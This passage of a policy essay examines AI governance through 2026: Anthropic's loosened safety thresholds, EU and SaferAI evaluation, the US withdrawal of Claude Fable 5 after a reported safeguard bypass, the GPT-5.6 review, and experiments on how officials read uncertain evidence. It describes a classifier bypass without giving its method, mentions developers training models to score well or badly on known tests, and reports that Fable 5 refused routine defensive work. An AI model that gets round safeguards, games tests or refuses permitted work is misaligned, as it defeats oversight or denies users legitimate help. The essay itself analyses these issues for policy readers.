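| October 2024: the ability to copy itself and survive online no longer triggers stronger safeguards, only more testing | Models at that level would not need the safeguards | An upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a week later |
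| 14 May 2025: the ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by a few employees hardly affects the main risks | Claude Opus 4 came out under ASL-3 eight days later |
| February 2026: the entry-level researcher threshold disappears | Part of the general rewrite | Opus 4.6 had just saturated the tests for it |
| May 2026: the threshold for new weapons becomes "functionally substitute" | It follows the feared scenario more closely | The Opus 4.8 system card came out two days later |
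| July 2026: steady progress no longer counts as crossing the research threshold | The threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration | The August Risk Report covered events up to a week later |

Every change in the table made a threshold or safeguard easier to satisfy, and each came close to a decision it could affect. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems that Anthropic made the changes to suit those decisions, because it now publishes so many models and reports that almost any date falls near one. People also tend to discover that a threshold is badly defined when a model approaches it, because they then have to work out what the wording means. The table also leaves out changes in the other direction. Anthropic added its first research threshold in October 2024 and one for state-run weapons programmes in March 2025, though these additions constrained it little at the time because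 no model was near them.

The claim that the early thresholds were badly drawn has some independent support. METR, which had no reason to protect Anthropic, agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research even though it had saturated the tests. This suggests that the tests were too easy, but it does not show that the threshold was in the wrong place. METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the danger from a large speed-up in research short of full automation, which an entry-level threshold could have caught. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that earlier and more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, but sets none.

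Anthropic's November 2026 announcement is the best evidence against the strong form of the objection. The company had reworded the research threshold twice that year and could have done so again, but it declared the threshold met. By then, though, crossing it placed very little burden on the company. The Opus 4 decision remains the clearest case in which Anthropic accepted a real burden because it was unsure, and even then it had scaled back the security standard the week before.

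The critics seem right about the practice, though Anthropic seems right about many of the individual thresholds. A company could respect both points by judging models already in testing under the old wording and applying the new wording only to later ones. If that would be absurd in a particular case, the company could at least publish the verdict under both wordings.

### What outsiders require and what they can check

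The European Union has tried to make developers decide in advance how much risk they will accept. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is a recognized way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. For each major risk, a developer that signs must define measurable tiers, usually based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its models have not yet reached. It must explain why it considers the risk acceptable below a given tier, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it.

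The code thus puts the burden of proof on the developer, as American law does with a drug company. Unlike a drug company, the developer also chooses the standard of proof. Regulators can question the developer's criteria, but the code contains no figure for an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

California's law similarly requires large developers to publish a framework, and it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. Vague commitments are hard to violate, so such a law may reward companies for writing vague frameworks.

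Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored what 12 companies promise in their frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers published a score, their reasoning and any relevant quotations for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so a company can point to the exact judgement it disputes.

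Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, a definition the EU code calls for. Most frameworks used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without conditions an outsider could check. It was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

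The totals are low partly because the standard is demanding. SaferAI developed it from industries that have had decades to improve. The scores also measure written commitments rather than behaviour, so a company could score well and ignore its framework, or score badly and be careful. The comparison between companies is therefore more useful than the percentages. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that its score describes.

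The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 reports in which government institutes, academics and independent testers had evaluated leading models since March 2023. Among the 1,120 findings in those reports, it identified 179 that pointed to a significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had published and linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access.

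The true rate of inaction is probably lower, though the study cannot show by how much, because companies can fix a problem without announcing it or crediting the people who found it. The missing record is also a problem for anyone deciding whether to rely on outside testing, because they can't tell whether an unannounced fix was made. Drug companies, by contrast, usually have to deal with any serious flaw the FDA finds before they can sell the drug. The Belfer Center researchers also looked for government responses. Of 211 adverse findings they could trace, 40 had some documented influence on policy, and only one led to binding action.

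## The US government's restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026

In June 2026 the US government intervened in two release decisions of the kind it had previously left to AI companies. It forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, and it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Both models were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which is useful for both defending and attacking computer systems.

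Officials imposed the restrictions before they had finished writing the rules for such cases. They have published very little of their evidence, so outsiders have to rely mostly on company statements and anonymous briefings to reporters, which conflict on important facts.

### Executive Order 14409

The rules were supposed to come from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. In April, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and had given access only to a limited group of organizations so they could look for vulnerabilities. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, traces the order to that announcement.

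The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires several agencies to develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

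The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer, though news reports often describe the period as a review before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

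The order also states that none of this authorizes a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. Just Security, a site on law and national security, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute. Formally, then, a developer could skip the process or release a model despite a bad result.

*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, warns that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, or that the review might be too short to find the risks. The tests also measure only cyber ability, so a model would not count as covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon, which was the concern behind Anthropic's Opus 4 decision.

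The agencies had until 1 August to finish the tests, the threshold and the framework. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June.

### Three days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together, and both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers blocked many cybersecurity-related requests. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government the planned release date several times and the government had not objected.

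Amazon researchers then reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon's point of contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

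An official said the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details. At about 5.30 p.m. Anthropic received a letter placing both models under export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

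Export controls normally limit what a company may send abroad, but these barred every foreign national from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The restriction was poorly suited to the reported problem. Amazon's report concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, and an American criminal could use a bypass as easily as a foreign criminal could. The users of Mythos 5, vetted organizations working on defence, also lost access to their model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary published soon afterwards, argues that the government was trying to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls to do so.

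### What officials had to go on

When officials sent the letter, they had Amazon's report, the calls from the other companies and Anthropic's response. Anthropic had told them that the bypass was fairly simple and did not show a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, and that other models could do the same things without a bypass. Anthropic stood to lose most from the restriction, so officials had good reason to check its claims before relying on them.

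They had no agreed threshold to compare the report with, because the classified tests did not exist yet. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set, and that anything at that level or above would have to go through the administration. This made one company's model the threshold, but left open whether to compare underlying models or what users could get from them through the safeguards. Fable 5's underlying model was over the threshold from the day it came out, regardless of the bypass. What users could get from it was under the threshold unless the bypass was serious.

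Anthropic notes that the industry has no common scale for the severity of a bypass and that governments have no standard for when to act on one. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Without one, the statement "the safeguards can be bypassed" is as imprecise as the word "pass". It can describe a trick that gets one harmless answer past an overcautious filter, or a method that unlocks everything the model can do.

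Anthropic considers this bypass close to harmless. The company had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that a bypass would have to get through a wide margin of harmless requests before it reached dangerous ones. Anthropic says the reported bypass got only into that margin, where the model did routine defensive work.

Lawrence Mulloy of NASA had defended the shuttle's O-rings with the same kind of argument about margin. Damage within a margin is still evidence that something is not working as its designers expected. Officials could reasonably have taken the bypass as a sign that a worse one would follow, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that they did think such bypasses were about to appear. The weakness in their position is that Anthropic had never promised to prevent every bypass, and had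 said at launch that doing so was probably impossible for any model.

### The missing baseline

The most useful missing fact was the baseline, meaning what attackers could already do without Fable 5. Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. All eight other models that Anthropic lists, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

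The risk prevented by withdrawing Fable 5 depends on how much the bypass adds to what criminals can already do with other models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals using the models already on the market have a 5% chance of carrying out a certain attack in a given month. If the bypass only lets Fable 5 do what those models do, keeping it available might raise the chance to 5.2%, so withdrawing it would prevent 0.2 percentage points of risk. If the bypass unlocks the full ability of Mythos 5, the chance might be 15%, and withdrawing Fable 5 would prevent 10 points. The phrase "national security threat" could describe either case, although withdrawal prevents 50 times as much risk in the second.

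By the same numbers, officials could have been right to act before they knew how serious the bypass was. If they thought there was a 10% chance that it was the serious kind, the expected extra risk was 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 1.18 points, 1 point of which came from the unlikely case. A short pause to find out could be justified because an attack, unlike a restriction, cannot be reversed.

That reasoning justifies a pause only for as long as it takes to check. Anthropic said publicly on 12 June that other models could find the same flaws, so it had evidently made some comparison by then. Government testers could probably have repeated that comparison within days, but the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Officials may have had other reasons for waiting. One official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, which would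 take time even if the bypass was mild.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, quotes their finding that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The assessment came too late to affect the June decision. It also does not show that Kimi K3 was as dangerous as Mythos 5, because the quoted finding covers only attempts, not whether they succeeded. But as capable models with weak safeguards become available elsewhere, restricting an American model prevents less harm.

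### What the parties dispute

The administration objected to Anthropic's conduct as well as to the bypass. A senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic beforehand that this release would be the first test of the new order. On this account, Anthropic dismissed a real warning, and officials stopped trusting it to deal with the next one. A source who knew the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have imposed the restriction if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

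| Question | Administration's side | Anthropic's side | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the bypass unlock? | The full cyber abilities of the stronger model | Routine defensive work that weaker models can also do | An outside expert who read the report agreed with Anthropic |
| Did officials explain their concern? | They spoke with the company for hours | The first call gave no details | None published |
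| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | It brushed off the warning | It never refused to fix anything, and its executives were in touch within 15 minutes | None published |
| What had the five other companies found? | The same bypass, according to Fox Business | No public answer | Axios reports only that they called officials |

The outside expert was Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She said that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, and that the model had helped the researchers in the way it should help people defending their own systems. Anthropic chose to give her the report, but she was free to disagree with the company. CyberScoop also judged that the abilities described were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. The published evidence on the first question therefore favours Anthropic, but it is incomplete because the administration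 has not published its own analysis and Amazon declined to discuss what it told officials.

The dispute over the company's attitude is relevant but harder to assess. A developer controls its own safeguards, and one that ignores warnings is more likely to leave the next serious bypass open, so its attitude can justify a higher estimate of the probability of harm. But bias can easily distort a judgement about attitude, and this administration had already fallen out with Anthropic over military uses of its models and designated the company a supply chain risk. Transformer's commentary said it was hard to tell whether safety or hostility had motivated the decision. A threshold written in advance would have helped the administration show that it would treat any company the same way.

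### How the controls ended

The government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting past a filter that blocks 99% of attempts, and about a 10% chance of getting past one that blocks 99.9%. Anthropic says anything that gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

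The percentage also covers only the one bypass that Amazon found. Officials cared about whether the public could reach the model's dangerous abilities by any route, and the percentage is only a proxy for that. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 refused routine defensive work.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter seen by Reuters. According to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The terms include no test result or required level of performance, so an outsider cannot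 tell what would bring the controls back. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out, although the controls had been about their access.

The best independent evidence on the safeguards came from the federal government's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the earlier safeguards were already that strong, the case for the June directive looks weaker. But Anthropic had an interest in reporting a favourable verdict, and readers cannot see how the researchers tested the safeguards or what reservations they had.

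### GPT-5.6 and the permission that nobody gave

By then the administration had also intervened over GPT-5.6, this time before the release. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to offer the model at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model in advance. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, so Mythos was again the threshold.

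OpenAI started a limited preview the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not how the company preferred to release models in the long term. CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light", and the model went on general release two days later.

A White House official rejected that description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. That is an accurate reading of the executive order, but it is harder to reconcile with what Lutnick had said and done. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. A source said he had also wanted to be sure that every relevant part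 of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

No statute or order required OpenAI to wait, but its freedom to refuse also depended on what it expected to happen if it did. The government had just taken a rival's best model off the market, which the Center for American Progress argues was an implicit threat to every other developer. However, OpenAI's cooperation did not begin with that threat, because it had been working with officials on the release since before the Fable 5 directive.

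The public may learn less about a delay the government requested than about a licence it refused. An agency that refuses a licence normally has to say who decided and on what grounds, and the company can challenge the decision. If the government only made a request and the company agreed, there is no decision to explain, so nobody has to state what the tests measured, how GPT-5.6 scored, or what result would have led officials to ask for a longer delay.

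The review of GPT-5.6 was still much the better of the two. Officials saw the model's abilities before the public could use it, specialists tested it, and general release came only 13 days after the preview. This resembled the staged release described in the opening section, but the government approved the first users because it trusted them. A decision maker learns most from a staged release when the first users behave like the later ones, so a preview without incidents among trusted partners is weak evidence of what criminals will manage to do. The preview is more useful for giving defenders a head start, which is the executive order's stated purpose for early access.

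### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline. An official confirmed this on 3 August but did not describe the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

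Some of the framework's contents became public through people who had attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models, which users can access only through the developer, if they have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of government carry out the review, with no single office in charge. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they plan to release. This makes the results more relevant to the decision but leaves less time to fix problems found in testing.

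The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This gap is odd from a safety standpoint because a developer cannot withdraw an open model or add a classifier to copies people have already downloaded, so only a review before release can prevent harm. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported a day later that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

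Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the framework would keep changing. The argument is strongest for the tests themselves, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, much as a bank that knows the Federal Reserve's models can choose assets that score well. A hostile government could also learn from the tests which abilities American agencies look for.

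Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but sees none for hiding how the programme works. His distinction seems right, because the government could publish who decides, how long the review lasts, what happens when results conflict and how a company can object without revealing any test questions. The order classifies the tests and the threshold, but not the framework.

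Secrecy also affects companies outside the process. Many with less advanced models will probably not be covered, but they don't know how advanced a model must be before it is. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that critics warn the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The list of trusted partners raises the same concern, because a company on it can repair its systems before its competitors have seen the model, and the criteria for joining are not public.

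The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Five days later, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy had obtained 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly". On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not released it, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments.

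### The testing centre stops publishing

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Commerce Department and tests leading models by agreement with their developers. It also published its findings until June 2026. On 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they implemented the executive order. Gizmodo, citing the Journal, described a dispute inside the administration, in which some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

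Members of both parties objected to the halt. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", because other researchers build on its findings and it had used its reports to warn American companies about security flaws in Chinese models. Khanna complained in August that the centre had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it was supposed to study under the administration's own AI plan. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 still appeared in July, but Kimi K3 is a foreign model, and the two release decisions that most needed explaining concerned American ones.

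The centre's director left in April after four days in the job, and his successor resigned in July after about three months. The head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since.

By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials said the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that critics fear political staff could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

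No one has shown that the White House changed a test result, but there is reason for concern even without such proof. The FDA's statistical reviewer opposed aducanumab at a public meeting, where outsiders could weigh his reasons. If a tester at the centre had disagreed about Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, the public would probably not know. Publication protects independence partly because it lets outsiders see when the official verdict differs from the specialist's finding.

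### Who would have to prove what

The text of the executive order gives the government no power to stop a release, so inconclusive evidence would not prevent one. In practice, the burden of proof fell on the companies. Fable 5 stayed off the market until the Commerce Department was satisfied, and GPT-5.6 had only a limited release while officials tested it. American drug companies bear the same burden, but a statute specifies in advance what they have to show. Anthropic had no stated standard to meet, and it says it was not told at first what the problem was.

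Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, criticized the policy as "ad hoc" and "transactional". He thought the Biden administration's proposed rules were flawed and too complex, but at least predictable.

Congress has several alternatives that would divide the burden differently. The discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which members of both parties released days after the executive order, would leave most of it with the government. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the draft would establish CAISI in law, give it $100 million a year and the task of writing voluntary standards, and, for three years, override state laws on developing AI models. Because the standards would be voluntary, a company could still release a model that didn't meet them. The extra money would help the government find dangers, but the government would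 need some other power to act on them.

The Congressional Research Service also points to the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require developers to have certain models evaluated before deployment. A testing requirement ensures that some evidence exists, but it determines who bears the burden of proof only if the law also specifies what happens when the results are unclear, as they were for Opus 4.

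The FRONTIER Act, a later bipartisan bill, would put oversight of the most advanced models in a civilian-led federal framework. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor who also worked on the earlier draft, told Fortune that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Her argument is about who decides and who can watch, and it leaves open whether developers would have to prove a model safe or the agency would have to prove it dangerous. That choice would affect releases more than the agency's place in the government.

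Anthropic has itself called for binding rules that apply equally to every leading developer, and it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, provided the government discloses them and courts can review them. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also calls for legislation, because the next administration could easily undo any executive reform.

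A temporary power of this kind could let the burden of proof shift as evidence comes in. Officials who received a report like Amazon's could suspend a model on suspicion for a few days, which is roughly what the 10% chance in the example above would justify. To extend the suspension, they would have to show a court what the bypass made possible beyond what models already on sale could do. In June 2026, that rule would have forced the government to establish what those models could do, and to check Anthropic's claim about weaker models independently within days.

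## Experiments on how decision makers read uncertain findings

Outsiders cannot tell whether the officials who withdrew Fable 5 misread Amazon's report, because nobody knows what they would have done with a clearer one. Experiments can answer this kind of question by randomly assigning people to read different versions of the same finding, then comparing what the groups believe or decide.

### How officials learn from a new study

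In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government officials, such as programme officers, and the rest were aid-agency staff and researchers.

Each person first guessed how much a hypothetical programme, such as conditional cash payments to families, would raise school enrolment from 90%, by spreading probability over a range of possible effects. They then saw two invented study results, which included a figure two percentage points above or below their guess. The results came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. Each person then guessed again.

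Statistics gives a rule for how far the guess should move:

new guess = old guess + k × (study result − old guess), where k = P/(P + S)

A reader should move their guess a fraction k = P/(P + S) of the way toward a study's result. P is the variance of the guess, which measures how unsure the reader is, and S is the variance of the result. Suppose a reader expects 3 points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds 5. If the study's standard deviation is also 1, k is 1/2 and the new guess should be 4. If the study's standard deviation is 2, k is 1/5 and the new guess should be 3.4. A reader who ignores the confidence interval moves the same distance in both cases.

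People moved further towards good news than towards bad. In the analysis that allowed for noise in the answers, k was 0.17 higher for good news. People also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the interval, but that result is less certain because it was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the analysis. The answers were noisy, and only 55% of them gave a k between 0 and 1, where it should be.

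Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical respondent reading six new studies to see how much these biases could matter together. The respondent ends up expecting an effect of 4.5 points, while an unbiased reader with the same starting beliefs expects 4.1. The respondent's 95% interval is 2.2 points wide, when it should be 3.2. The narrow interval is probably the worse error for a go or no-go decision, because it makes a result seem more clearly above or below the threshold than it is.

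The participants did respond to uncertainty when they allocated money. Vivalt and Coville showed 308 of them real study results and asked them to divide funds between cash payments, school meals and further research, knowing that one person's choice would be carried out. When the intervals were wide, participants gave cash payments a share 8.4 percentage points smaller and research a share 5.7 points larger. They evidently understood that an imprecise result is a reason to find out more, even if their estimates did not fully reflect the imprecision.

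A follow-up experiment with paid online workers tested whether the format was part of the problem. The workers said how much they would pay for study results of varying precision. Someone following the statistical rule would have paid eight times as much for the most precise result as for the least precise. The workers offered only 1.3 times as much when precision was shown as a confidence interval, and 1.8 times as much when it was shown as a sample size. They also offered more for a 99% interval than for the equivalent 95% interval, although the two contain the same information.

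### Officials and the size of an effect

*Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) tests how officials respond to the size of a programme's benefit, but not how they respond to uncertainty about it. The 191 participants were US federal employees, mostly senior, who worked with evidence about programmes. Each read descriptions of six hypothetical programmes and chose the highest cost at which each would be worth funding. The researchers varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed the final outcome or only an intermediate step.

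The officials' valuations had an elasticity of 0.33, so each 1% increase in impact raised them by about a third of a percent. Some versions of a programme had 1,000 times the impact of others. At that elasticity, an official would value the higher-impact version only about ten times as highly.

They were particularly insensitive to the difference between a proxy measure and the real outcome. For example, a description might give the number of people who clicked on an advertisement for a health group and add that 1 in 100 of them would join. The elasticity for this feature was 0.23, so a hundredfold difference in real outcomes changed the valuation about threefold.

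Toma and Bell then tested two aids. One showed two versions of a programme side by side, which raised the elasticity by 0.26. The other, an "impact calculator", converted each possible cost into a yearly cost per person helped, which raised the elasticity by 0.20. With the calculator, a thousandfold difference in impact would change the valuation about fortyfold instead of tenfold.

An elasticity below 1 may be reasonable, because an official with a limited budget cannot offer 1,000 times as much money and may value a programme for other reasons. But the calculator used only numbers that the officials already had, so its effect suggests that some of them had found the arithmetic too hard to do in their heads. Officials may also have inferred from the calculator which answer the researchers wanted. The side-by-side result is harder to apply, because a real decision maker rarely sees two versions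 of the same product that differ in only one respect.

Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, ran a larger experiment that covers the quality of evidence as well as the size of the effect. They surveyed 1,713 US local government employees in November 2025. Participants compared pairs of invented programme evaluations, each described in a table with up to 15 rows, and said which programme they would recommend, if either. The researchers randomised the contents of each row to measure how much each row affected the recommendations.

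| Change in the table | Effect on the chance of a recommendation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | +8.9 |
| Low instead of high cost | +5.7 |
| Statistically significant instead of insignificant | +4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus groups | +2.2, which could be chance |

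The officials gave a large effect the same weight whether it came from a randomised experiment or from focus groups. They also rated programmes with large effects as better evaluated, although the evaluations were otherwise identical. A statistician would advise nearly the opposite, because small or weak studies produce large effects by chance more often than big, careful ones do.

Officials were also more likely, by more than 10 points, to recommend a programme with a large effect when they read the effect as a percentage change rather than a change in percentage points. For example, a rise from 4% to 6% can be described as an increase of 50% or of 2 percentage points. Similarly, the results of Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 could be reported as a factor of 2.5 or as a gain of 38 points.

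Only 0.7% of the people Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, and 2.5% of participants were elected officials. Their results fit Toma and Bell's if officials react strongly to whether an effect is large but have little sense of how much larger one effect is than another.

### What readers take "very unlikely" to mean

Many reports express probabilities in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, gives these words fixed meanings. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a probability above 90%.

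In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understood the panel's probability words. They recruited 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students, and showed them 13 sentences based on the panel's report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability its writers meant. Some saw only the words, some could also look up the panel's definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence. The table combines the first two groups as "words only".

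| Term | IPCC meaning | Median estimate, words only | Median estimate, range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the median reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and a quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Adding numerical ranges reduced the share of estimates outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%, but many readers were still wrong even when they could see the definitions. When Budescu and colleagues printed narrower ranges, readers' own ranges for "very likely" also narrowed, from 23 points to 11.

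The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the test in other countries, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that people in every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, about 27% interpreted the words as the panel did, and 40% did so when the numbers appeared beside the words.

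Another remedy is to change the definitions to match ordinary usage. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived definitions from the way people already use the words. Readers understood these better than the definitions used by the IPCC and by American and British intelligence bodies. For the climate terms, Budescu reports that the share of readings that matched the definitions rose from 26% to about 40% in British and Australian samples. Part of that gain comes from defining "very likely" and "very unlikely" to cover wider ranges, which makes those terms less precise.

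Even a reader who knows the panel's definition of "very unlikely" may not learn enough from the phrase to decide. Under the 5% threshold from the opening section, a harm described this way could have a probability of 1%, which means go, or 9%, which means stop. A reader who takes the phrase to mean 33% will stop in both cases.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Writers often leave out uncertainty because they fear that readers will stop believing them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested whether this happens, four online and one on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second also saw a range,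 from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 when it appeared alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Only the drop with the vague sentence was clearly larger than chance could explain. Trust in the report's writers did not change with the range. It fell slightly with the vague sentence, but that drop did not recur in the second experiment.

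Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. The range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. Results vary between countries. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025) reports that a margin of error combined with a plain-language explanation reduced trust in Norway, while the reduction in the United States was smaller and could have been due to chance.

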